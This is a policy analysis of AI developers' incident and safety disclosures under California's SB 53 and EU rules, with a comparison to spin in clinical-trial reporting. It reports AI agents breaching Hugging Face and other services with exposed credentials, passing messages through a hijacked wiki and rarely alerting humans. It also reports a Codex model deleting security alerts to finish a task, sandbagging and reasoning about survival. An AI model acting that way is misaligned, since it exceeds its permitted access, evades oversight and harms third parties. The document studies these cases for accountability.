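The first statement is candid but carefully presented. Its title says that OpenAI and Hugging Face "partner to address security incident during model evaluation", and only the opening paragraph discloses that one partner's models had attacked the other. OpenAI (2026) described the attack as unprecedented and as involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", explained that the models had been "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal, and invited security teams to apply for access to its models. A reader could conclude that OpenAI had extremely capable models that had focused too narrowly on a test.

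The sentence about detection shows how a developer can frame an incident without saying anything false. OpenAI's security team did discover the activity internally, but on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. OpenAI acknowledged in the statement that Hugging Face had already begun containing the damage when the two companies made contact, but it gave no dates, so readers couldn't tell how late OpenAI's discovery was.

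OpenAI had a reasonable excuse for some of the omissions. It published the July statement a day after connecting its agents to the attack, called the findings preliminary and promised a fuller report. In an update on July 28, it added that the models had used exposed credentials to get into accounts on four other services. In the August post, it explained that the leaders who handled an earlier security problem on July 5 hadn't understood what the messages between agents meant. Whoever wrote the July statement may not have known about those messages.

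By August, the company was using much stronger language. It called the agents' actions misaligned, said that the incident "should never have occurred", and admitted that early signs should have led to a quicker response. It also published alarming extracts from the agents' reasoning. A company interested only in minimising the incident wouldn't have made such damaging admissions.

The post is still more reassuring than the outside report in some respects. OpenAI quotes agents that declined to take part and agents that talked each other out of emailing a stranger, and concludes that some ethical boundaries could remain active. Wijk and colleagues describe the same email exchange, but add that such concerns only rarely limited what the agents did. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% joined in. The investigators found no more than six agents that even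 considered alerting a human, and none that did. OpenAI's examples are true, but a reader who saw only those would overestimate how often the agents held back.

OpenAI also wrote that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Outsiders can't easily check this. The company had also improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so detecting that incident is weak evidence that they would detect a different one.

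Forlini noted that OpenAI's technical report contains less hard evidence than Hugging Face's post-mortem and omits the prompt the agents received. Readers need the prompt to judge how far the agents departed from their instructions. The outside report partly filled this gap by explaining that the instructions told agents to use one particular method and warned that they would fail if they used another. A final report under the European Code would have to include the inputs, but only regulators would be sure to see it.

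The outside report also has limits, most of which OpenAI set. The investigators could examine only events from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the first signs in May and the days when OpenAI realised what had happened. They agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage or the quality of its response. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though the investigators said that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they noted. The investigators also edited the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response to OpenAI's comments.

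One of the seven questions they answered came from OpenAI, which asked whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. They said it had, because it included so many impossible tasks. This finding is useful, but it also lets a developer blame the test.

The investigators took no payment and spent only six days on the premises. They had so much material that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it, although Sol was one of the models involved. They warned that its summaries might be too charitable to the agents or exaggerate how impressive they were. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders in but object that the company chose the investigators and decided what they saw. Even so, the investigators' report contains most of the facts that make the other accounts look incomplete, including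 the scale of the attack and the tampering.

### When the victim has already gone public

OpenAI published far more about the breach than any state report would have contained. If the breach had been reportable in California, the company would have had until August 4 to send a few lines to an office that keeps them confidential. By then, the public already had OpenAI's statement, two updates and Hugging Face's post-mortem. This does not by itself show that voluntary disclosure works or that the gap in SB 53 did no harm.

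The trouble with this conclusion is that Hugging Face's notice had already made silence risky for OpenAI. The public knew that somebody's model had attacked Hugging Face, and the company had thousands of records that might eventually show whose. If OpenAI had kept quiet and Hugging Face had then traced the attack, the concealment would have become a scandal of its own. OpenAI's decision to disclose is therefore weak evidence of what it would do with a finding that no outsider knows about.

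Other incidents reveal more about developers' willingness to disclose, but the evidence is mixed. KQED reported that on July 20, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. No victim had forced that announcement, although OpenAI made it on the day it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing its own records, which is better evidence of willingness to disclose. But it looked only after OpenAI's announcement, when regulators and journalists had begun to wonder what else had happened. The explanation that somebody misconfigured the test environment also draws attention to the set-up, even though the models still entered systems without permission.

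Reuters, rather than OpenAI, revealed another incident in September. According to Mission Local, OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that they took over a dormant wiki and used it to pass messages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but wouldn't say when, so outsiders can't tell whether the company reported promptly or only once it expected the story to come out. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* covers a separate case, the RubyGems incident. The Commission told Euractiv that the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI about it but had received no formal report. Euractiv adds that the Act doesn't make clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

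These cases suggest that developers readily disclose incidents once a victim, a rival or a reporter has made it risky to stay silent. They are much weaker evidence of how developers handle incidents that remain inside a company. A reporting duty would make the most difference for those internal incidents, but SB 53 requires a report of them only if the deception category applies.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

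On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted the law to require more of developers in addition to reporting incidents. They would have to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as break-ins and access to confidential information, and meet stricter security requirements throughout development.

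On a generous reading, OpenAI had learned from its mistake. It wasn't running its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning, on the tests that led to the breach. A monitoring duty would have required these monitors or something similar. It would also make it harder for developers to deliberately avoid learning about problems.

The less generous reading is that the request helped OpenAI's business and reputation. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control systems company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new requirements could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies, because smaller developers would struggle to pay for the staff and technology. OpenAI had made a similar argument against state rules a year earlier, warning Governor Newsom that young firms often can't absorb compliance costs the way large ones can. The request also let OpenAI appear as an advocate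 of safety five days before it published an account of its own failures.

Kimura thinks both readings could be true. If the new duties applied only to companies above SB 53's revenue threshold, they would spare the start-ups he worries about. They could still hurt OpenAI's large rivals, because OpenAI was already paying for much of this monitoring and would lose little if they had to do the same.

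Senator Wiener also became more critical of what SB 53 left out. In July he told KQED that he still considered the law strong, but by September he was telling Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the breach. OpenAI's proposal, as Quiroz-Gutierrez describes it, might not have covered it. The proposal would make developers more likely to notice that a model had broken into another company, but they would still have to tell the state only if the break-in met the definition of a critical safety incident.

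## What developers have published since the laws took effect

OpenAI wrote its accounts of the Hugging Face breach in an emergency, after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly. Most of what developers publish about misalignment appears in more routine documents, namely frameworks and system cards. Several companies published both voluntarily before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so readers can compare those earlier documents with the ones the law now requires. The newer frameworks cover more topics, but it is much less clear that they are more candid.

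### Separate documents for the law

Before the laws took effect, OpenAI's main safety framework was its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it last updated in April of that year. On May 28, 2026, the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it names as its frontier AI framework under SB 53 and which also serves as the public summary of its European framework. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic had already made a similar split. It has had a separate Frontier Compliance Framework since December 2025, alongside its older Responsible Scaling Policy.

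The table compares OpenAI's two documents on the points that matter most for misalignment.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm covered** | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage |
| **Misalignment** | Topics for further research, such as deliberate underperformance on tests and undermining safeguards | "Loss of control" is a risk category with three tiers |
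| **Safeguards** | Listed beside each capability threshold | "Appropriate" measures, suited to the model and its use |
| **At the most dangerous level** | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Don't deploy unless further measures bring the risk down to an acceptable level |

The law lowered OpenAI's threshold for harm. OpenAI had set it many times higher when it was free to choose, though it says in the new document that the earlier document may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI also gives loss of control a firmer place than before, probably because the European Code requires signatories to analyse it. But it calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and they still describe a model's capabilities rather than its tendencies. A model reaches the middle tier if, among other things, it can reliably evade several methods of detection.

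SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its new document, but the promise to halt development is in the old one, the Preparedness Framework. A false public claim about following that framework might still violate the law's false-statement clause, but simply failing to follow it would probably be harder to punish than if OpenAI had made it the legal document.

This arrangement is defensible. A company would write down fewer ambitions if it had to treat each one as a legal commitment, and a voluntary document lets it try out ideas it may have to abandon. However, readers have to work out which of two overlapping documents the company can be held to.

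### What changed in the 2026 revisions

Zhu's work on how developers revise their frameworks is the closest thing to a study of compliance with these laws. The table shows eight of the revisions. A change counts as material if it alters, for example, what a commitment covers, what triggers it or how strongly it binds the company. The last column gives the share of material changes that a reader could not clearly identify from the developer's own account.

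| Revision | Finished | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not clearly identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0** | Before SB 53 took effect | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| **Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0** | After | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| **Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0** | Before | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| **Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1** | After | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| **OpenAI, beta to 2** | Before | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
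| **Meta, 1.1 to 2** | After | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| **xAI, February to August 2025** | Before | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account published |
| **xAI, December 2025 to June 2026** | After | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

The last column should have fallen if the duty to justify changes had made developers more open about them. Including Microsoft and the Korean company Naver, whose revisions also came after January 2026, the share of changes that developers didn't clearly identify rose from 60% before the duty took effect to 67% after. That difference could be due to chance. Of the two companies with accounts from both periods, Google DeepMind became clearer and Anthropic less clear. Zhu draws no causal conclusion from so few revisions. They are still evidence against any large, general improvement.

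Meta's revision added 57 commitments, more than any other revision in the study, and strengthened slightly more commitments than it weakened. A company that had published little had to publish more to reach the new legal minimum.

In version 3.0, by contrast, Anthropic dropped its promises to pause development on its own if its models became too dangerous, and it separated what it would do itself from what it recommended for the whole industry. It explained its reasons at length in its account of the changes, which is roughly what counts as a justification under SB 53. But 27 of the 86 material changes don't appear in that account, even in general terms. One was the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

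Another was the transfer of commitments on security audits to a compliance document, which the account never connects with them. Zhu groups moved commitments with weakened ones, and for a reader trying to find them that is fair. Legally the move may have had the opposite effect, since a promise in the document that Anthropic wrote for the new laws is easier to enforce than one in a voluntary policy. (The overall picture doesn't depend on this. About three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments were weakenings or removals whether or not Zhu counted the moves.)

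Anthropic also publishes a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for most revisions of its policy, which is an easy way for a company to disclose changes more clearly. The redline for version 3.1 showed all five material changes from version 3.0, while Anthropic's two written summaries left two of them unclear. Anthropic published no redline for version 3.0, the policy's largest revision.

xAI has given no account of any revision, including the one in June 2026, when SB 53 was in force. Whether it owed a justification depends on whether the revised document is the one it uses to comply, and on whether the changes were "material", a word the statute leaves undefined. Zhu also found nine cases across the industry in which a company had replaced a file with altered text under the same address or version label. Only two of these involved material changes, but somebody who had downloaded the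 earlier file would have no way of knowing that it was out of date.

### Misalignment results in system cards

Zhu left system cards out of the study, so the evidence on how developers present actual findings comes from individual documents. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on February 5, is one of the first from a large developer under the new law. It includes misalignment results from tests by the outside evaluator Apollo Research, and OpenAI discusses some of them fairly openly.

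Apollo tested whether GPT-5.3-Codex could sabotage AI research, for instance by secretly inserting a flaw into another model. Scored on its best of ten attempts at each task, the model averaged 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and it also beat human experts. OpenAI also reports that the tasks were short, that they took place in an isolated environment, and that the instructions told the model to commit sabotage. The score therefore measures skill and is little evidence of whether the model would sabotage anything unprompted.

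The results on what the model tends to do are vaguer. OpenAI reports that Apollo found "overall low rates of covert deceptive behaviors", similar to those of earlier models. It adds that low doesn't mean zero, but gives no rate. The model also sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology, and in some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. OpenAI doesn't say how often this happened or how many runs Apollo examined.

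The caveats are uneven in a similar way. OpenAI lists several sound reasons why the sabotage score might overstate the danger in practice, but none why Apollo's tests might have understated how often the model deceives people. For example, it doesn't mention that the model might have recognised a test and behaved better. Nothing in the passage is false, and OpenAI did include the remark about survival, which a company bent on reassurance would have cut. But the passage gives readers a number and its limits for the sabotage skill, and describes the deception only with an adjective.

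Where a finding appears in a report also matters. Apollo's findings appear under "Capabilities Assessment", in a subsection on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Another finding is deeper in the hacking results. In one exercise, the model set off so many alarms that the test environment stopped it from finishing. It found a key in a log, used it to enter the system that held the alerts, deleted them and completed the task. After OpenAI closed the gap, the model kept trying similar tricks without success.

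OpenAI describes this as "realistic but unintended tradecraft". The label is defensible, because the exercise was about getting past a network's defences and the model had been told to attack it. But the model also erased the record of its own actions by a route OpenAI hadn't planned, and the card's later section on misalignment doesn't mention this. OpenAI writes there that it has no evidence yet that the model tends towards "such misalignment", meaning copying itself out of the company or sabotaging research. That claim is narrow enough to be consistent with everything Apollo found.

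It is hard to see any effect of the law here. The card compares Apollo's findings with earlier ones on GPT-5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, so OpenAI was commissioning or allowing this kind of test before it had to report anything. The card also gives rates in some places but not others, as SB 53 allows.

Other companies made different choices under the same statute. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a review on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, with a 212-page system card and a sabotage report of about 50 more pages. OpenAI's card was shorter, at 33 pages, partly because GPT-5.3-Codex was only for coding. Anthropic also disclosed a risk that few readers would have known to ask about. According to the same review, the company acknowledged that, short of time, it had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested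 Opus 4.6, and that a misaligned model could have exploited this.

The reviewer also complains that Google had just released an updated Gemini 3 Deep Think without discussing safety. If that is right, Google may have judged that the update didn't change the model enough to require a report.

Three companies, all large enough that they must publish the fuller report, released cards of quite different lengths in the same month. This suggests that company policy still determines most of what readers learn, although a long card isn't necessarily a candid one.

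### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The same system card led to the first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes in AI companies' policies, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework required and SB 53 had made binding. Fortune reported the allegation on February 10 in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

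OpenAI had decided to treat the model as "High" for cybersecurity. For that level, the safeguards column in the Preparedness Framework's table calls for protections "against misalignment" before large-scale internal deployment, meaning heavy use inside OpenAI, and attaches no further condition. These protections are meant to stop a model from, for example, deceiving staff or disabling their monitoring.

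In a note in the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and so did not need the safeguards. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

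The framework's wording gives OpenAI's position some support. The risk column describes how a model could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it makes sense to read a safeguard in light of the risk it addresses. A separate table requires a report on misalignment safeguards for a model with long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category. If a High rating in cybersecurity were enough on its own, that rule would add little for models with that rating.

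It would still add something for models rated High in biology or self-improvement, so the separate table doesn't settle the matter. The condition also appears in the column on risk but not in the column on safeguards. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that he had read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous, and the LessWrong reviewer agreed. Their reading is more natural, but a court could accept OpenAI's, particularly since SB 53 has no rule for interpreting a framework.

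OpenAI's claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy is a weaker part of its argument. The company acknowledged in the card that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and its own staff's judgement. Elsewhere in the card, it wrote that the hacking results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

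OpenAI also had doubts about the cybersecurity rating, but in that case it applied the High level because it couldn't rule that level out. If it had done the same for autonomy, then under its own reading of the framework it would have needed the safeguards.

OpenAI didn't claim to have them. It wrote that its monitoring of internal use checked the model's actions only after they happened and wouldn't be adequate for a formal safeguards report. So the two sides agreed on most of the facts, and the case depended on a phrase and an untested ability.

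The Midas Project's complaint has had no visible result. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty over the release has become public. OpenAI promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the Preparedness Framework, but by September Zhu, who set out to collect every public version, had found none later than April 2025. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May, doesn't repeat the disputed requirement in its risk tiers or its section on mitigations. OpenAI said it wrote that document because it needed to explain its legal compliance, and there is no evidence that the dispute was a reason. But a similar complaint would now have much less text to support it.

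*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their frameworks and reports leave a written record that can be used against them later. In this case, outsiders used the record to find a discrepancy and got an answer from the company within five days. They couldn't get any further, because the record had no consequences until an official chose to act on it.

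It may also have taught other companies the wrong lesson, that promising less is safer. The LessWrong reviewer, who thought OpenAI had broken the law, said SB 53 was in effect punishing the company for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them. The reviewer also thought the possible fines were too small to justify delaying a release by even a day. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" given how lenient the law is.

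### What the transparency indices measure

Several organisations grade developers on their openness or safety, but none designed its scores to measure whether the laws have worked.

The latest Foundation Model Transparency Index can serve only as a baseline, because researchers finalised the scores before October 2025, three months before SB 53 took effect (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). They scored 13 companies' disclosures on 100 indicators (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Transparency declined after an earlier improvement, which at least means that it wasn't improving steadily under the voluntary system. Even that decline is hard to interpret, since the researchers added new indicators and made several old ones stricter in the same year.

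The reports from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, are better timed. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) came out in December, just before the law took effect, and its *AI Safety Index* (2026) followed in July. For the 2026 edition, seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies, gathered up to June 3 and organised under 37 indicators. They graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

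| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 | Information sharing, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| **OpenAI** | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| **Google DeepMind** | C | C | C | B- |
| **Meta** | D | D+ | C- | D+ |
| **xAI** | D | F | D | D |

Meta's grade rose, OpenAI's and xAI's fell, and the other two companies' stayed the same, so SB 53 does not appear to have raised grades across the board. The institute says companies have published "fuller frameworks" as legal deadlines approached, but that these have "weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. This fits what Zhu found in the texts, especially Meta's.

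The grades are much less informative about framing. An index can record that a company published a misalignment result without showing whether the company summarized it fairly. A card reporting that a model's accounts of its work were "98.5% accurate" would earn the same credit for disclosure as one explaining that the model had hidden three errors. The institute's reviewers also consider matters unrelated to reporting. The information-sharing grade partly reflects whether a company endorsed an October 2025 public statement on superintelligence, and the July edition added indicators on military use and on how companies respond to harm, so a lower overall grade doesn't necessarily mean that a company disclosed less. Four of the five companies in the table answered the institute's survey, but xAI did not.

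The reviewers did describe something close to spin. They judged that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, leaders' reassuring public statements diverged from what the companies did commercially and from their positions on legislation. That judgement is about how companies talk about their own conduct, and is not based on comparing a particular finding with the evidence behind it.

Developers can also disclose information privately, where no index will count it. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which follows 13 organisations, warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly have companies disclose information "behind closed doors". The report covers the effects of models after release, not misalignment, but the description fits California's confidential summaries and the European Model Report. A company could be telling officials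 far more than it did in 2025 while its public documents stay the same.

### Separating the law from other causes

In their 2026 frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped their promises to pause work, the institute reports. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built anything lasting to replace it. The law itself might be a cause, since leaving such a promise in a framework becomes a legal risk once a state can enforce it.

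The dates are evidence against that explanation. In April 2025, before Senator Wiener had turned SB 53 into a transparency bill, OpenAI gave itself room to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones. Google DeepMind also finished its version 3.0 before the law took effect. That version let the company consider how much risk its model added beyond what competitors' models already posed. Anthropic weakened its voluntary policy later, but by then it had a separate document for legal compliance, so it had less need to do so for fear of prosecutors. Competition explains all of these revisions better, and some of the companies gave it as their reason.

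Stronger models have also changed the documents, because a company whose new model is much better at sabotage has more to report, whatever the law says. Public alarm matters too. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules because of its agents' breakout. In July, KQED found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly admitted that a model had escaped containment. California's law can't explain why these two disclosed this first, since it also applied to Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which had announced nothing at the time. Meta did so soon afterwards.

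Even a clear change in what developers published in January 2026 couldn't be attributed to California's SB 53 alone, because the European duties had begun five months earlier and OpenAI wrote a single document for both. The law's effect is also hard to detect because, as CSIS points out, the state laws that passed mirror what the industry was already doing. SB 53's main effect may have been to stop companies from publishing less, and nobody can observe the documents they would otherwise have withdrawn.

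A better test would compare results the law covers with results it doesn't, within the same company over the same months. A researcher could take a developer's models on either side of SB 53's computing threshold and check whether the system cards give a rate, the number of trials and the test conditions for each misalignment result. The researcher would also record where each result appears and what conclusion follows it. Competition and public alarm would affect both groups of models, so if the cards improved only above the threshold, the law would be the most likely cause. The researcher would need to know how much computing power was used to train each model, and a company might well use the same template for all its system cards, which would hide a real effect.

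To measure spin, the researcher would also need something to check the cards against, which outside evaluators could provide. If Apollo published its own full report on each model, readers could compare it with the developer's summary to see what the developer had left out, and whether it left out less once misleading statements became illegal.

New York will provide another opportunity to test whether a law's wording changes what developers commit to, when its stricter demand for frameworks written "in detail" takes effect in January 2027. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* provides a good baseline. It scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria in late 2025, from 0 to 100%, with "we may consider" scoring lower than "we will". If someone scored the same companies in December 2026 and again a few months later, a sudden rise in firm and specific commitments would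 be hard to attribute to anything but the law's new wording.

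## What disclosure laws did to spin in medicine, finance and other fields

California's law is less than a year old, so there is little to measure yet. Drug companies, listed companies, carmakers and restaurants have had disclosure duties for much longer, and in some of these fields researchers could compare what people published with an independent record of what had happened. The best evidence comes from medicine, partly because researchers have counted cases of spin there for more than fifteen years.

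### Naming the measure before the result

A clinical trial measures many things, such as deaths, blood pressure and days in hospital. Researchers who choose their main measure after seeing the results can usually find one that improved. Registration is meant to prevent this by having researchers enter the trial in a public database before the results come in and name its primary outcome, the measure by which others should judge it. The main US database, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000.

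*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had a registration that predated its results, and 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 later trials were registered before publication, and 2 (8%) reported such a benefit.

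Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart disease. If investigators had been free to pick a main outcome after the trial, nearly half could have announced a success, close to the old rate. Kaplan and Irvin also ruled out some other explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo barely changed, and nearly all trials of this size are published, so unpublished failures can't explain much of the difference.

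They don't claim that registration caused the fall. Ordinary care for heart patients improved over the same years, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute became more closely involved in running trials. Their tables also show that many of the early trials measured something like blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, which is easier to change than the number of deaths. But that doesn't explain the fall, because successes also dropped from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21 among trials that mainly counted deaths or events such as strokes.

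A rate of 8% is low even for large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials (about 28%) favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Some of the drop may be specific to this institute. But the twelve trials with a success elsewhere in their data are good evidence that naming the measure in advance removes an easy way to mislead. An AI company that measures deception in twenty ways and reports only the one that improved misleads in the same way.

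### What changed when a regulator had the full results

Researchers need to know the true result to detect spin. They can find it for new drugs in the United States because companies must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) their trial plans in advance and all their results afterwards, and the agency publishes its reviews of the drugs it approves.

*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* used those reviews to follow 105 trials of antidepressants. The FDA considered 52 of them negative or questionable. Companies did not publish 27 of these. Another ten appeared in journals as successes because the articles left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the primary outcome with a secondary one. Five more reported the right outcome, but their abstracts concluded that the treatment worked. At most ten of the 52 were published without serious distortion.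 Misleading wording was the least common of the three problems, so a rule that dealt only with wording would have missed most of the distortion.

Misleading reporting of antidepressant trials has become less common. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared 12 older antidepressants with four that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Companies published only 4 of 37 unfavourable trials of the older drugs in a way that agreed with the FDA's conclusion, compared with 7 of 15 for the newer drugs. Journal articles exaggerated the older drugs' effect by 0.10 on a standard scale (0.41 instead of 0.31) and the newer drugs' effect by 0.05.

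Of the other eight unfavourable trials of newer drugs, six were never published. The remaining two appeared in a single article, which pooled them and used a secondary method of handling patients who dropped out. This produced a significant result, which the article reported in its abstract. It reported the separate failures only from the fifth page of the results section. The invented AI company did something very similar when it pooled 200 test runs with 1,800 easier ones.

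Two other studies looked directly at the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, which required companies to register most drug trials and post their results. *Association of the FDA Amendment Act with trial registration* (Phillips, Desai and colleagues, 2017) examined 183 trials of drugs for heart disease and diabetes. The published interpretation agreed with the FDA reviewer's in 84% of published trials before the law and 97% after it, and whenever the two disagreed, the published one was more favorable to the drug.

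Those percentages slightly overstate the improvement, because more of the later trials succeeded and a successful trial needs no spin. A fairer comparison uses only the trials that the FDA's reviewers didn't consider positive. Before the law, 15 of the 17 published articles on these trials were more favorable than the FDA's review. After the law, two of seven were. Seven is a small number, but a change that large would be unlikely to happen by chance.

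*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) found the same pattern in 142 trials of drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions. Before the law, a favourable trial was about 2.5 times as likely as an unfavourable one to be published in a journal without a misleading interpretation. Afterwards it was 1.2 times as likely, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

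The improvement can't all be credited to the 2007 law. Leading medical journals began requiring trial registration in 2005, and lawsuits had embarrassed several drug companies. Turner and colleagues think transparency might have improved substantially without the policy changes. They also describe enforcement as lax, with more than $5 billion in fines uncollected. Even so, all three studies found less distortion in the newer trials, although two of their samples overlap, since three of the four newer antidepressants that Turner and colleagues examined also appear in Zou and colleagues' sample.

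### The spin that survived

Those studies mostly count cases where an article contradicted the FDA's overall verdict, but much spin is subtler. In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, Boutron and colleagues (2010) reviewed 616 trial reports published in December 2006 and selected the 72 that had a clear primary outcome and found no significant benefit on it. They defined spin as reporting that highlights a benefit despite the nonsignificant result, or distracts readers from that result, whatever the author's motive.

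They found spin in the conclusions of 58% of the abstracts and 50% of the main texts, and in 18% of the titles. Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017), in *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, reviewed 35 reports and found a similar figure for abstracts of this kind of trial, a median of about 60%. In one sample they mention, of 43 wound-care trials, 74% of the articles reported a nonsignificant result in the main text, but only 28% did so in the abstract. Many doctors read only the abstract. An AI developer would be doing something equivalent if it reported a bad result in a system card but left it out of the launch announcement.

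Registration alone seems to do little to reduce spin. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* (Won, Kim and colleagues, 2019) examined acupuncture trials. Among those with a disappointing main result, the abstract's conclusion contained spin in 27 of 52 registered trials and 17 of 26 unregistered ones, a difference that could be due to chance. *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* found no significant difference in the amount of spin between trials with and without a registered plan, and no improvement over the years. Better-conducted trials had less spin.

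Won and colleagues' figures also give some support to the idea that disclosure rules change the form of spin. In 15 of the 17 unregistered cases, the researchers ignored the failed main result, and in the other two they presented it as showing that the treatments worked equally well. In seven of the 27 registered cases, the researchers admitted that the main result had failed and then stressed some other benefit. This is still spin, but it's milder because a careful reader can find the true result. The numbers are small, and researchers who register their trials may differ in other ways from those who don't.

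Registration also has not stopped researchers from changing their outcome measures. Won and colleagues compared 64 acupuncture trials with their registered plans and found different primary outcomes in 25. In most of these, the change made the result look more significant. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* found a change in 130 of 389 trials across medicine, and *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found a major discrepancy in 76 of 285 gastroenterology trials.

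Prestigious journals don't prevent outcome switching either. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked new trials in five leading journals that had publicly endorsed standards against it, and sent the editors a correction letter for each of 58 misreported trials. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* reports that the project covered 67 trials. Those trials omitted 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without disclosing the change. Registration made it possible to count these changes, but someone still had to compare each registration with the published paper, and the journals apparently hadn't.

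Spin fell sharply in the studies of new drugs and hardly at all in acupuncture and physiotherapy, partly because the studies measured different things. A law can stop authors from calling a failed trial a success without stopping them from stressing whatever went well. Another plausible explanation, which none of these studies tested, is that drug companies knew the FDA had their data and would publish its own interpretation, whereas an acupuncture researcher faced only a database entry that few people would look up.

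### Company filings and the question of what is material

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must file an annual report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Auditors check the financial statements, which follow detailed accounting rules, but managers have much more freedom in the surrounding text. In 2008 the accounting scholar Feng Li found that companies with lower earnings tended to write annual reports that were harder to read. Managers may have been hiding bad news in long sentences, though bad news also takes more explaining.

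Research on tone is more informative because it compares a company's wording with its accounts. Xuan Huang, Siew Hong Teoh and Yinglei Zhang found in 2014 that when an earnings announcement was more upbeat than the company's numbers justified, worse results tended to follow. Nobody could make this comparison for a system card that describes deception as "low" and gives no rate.

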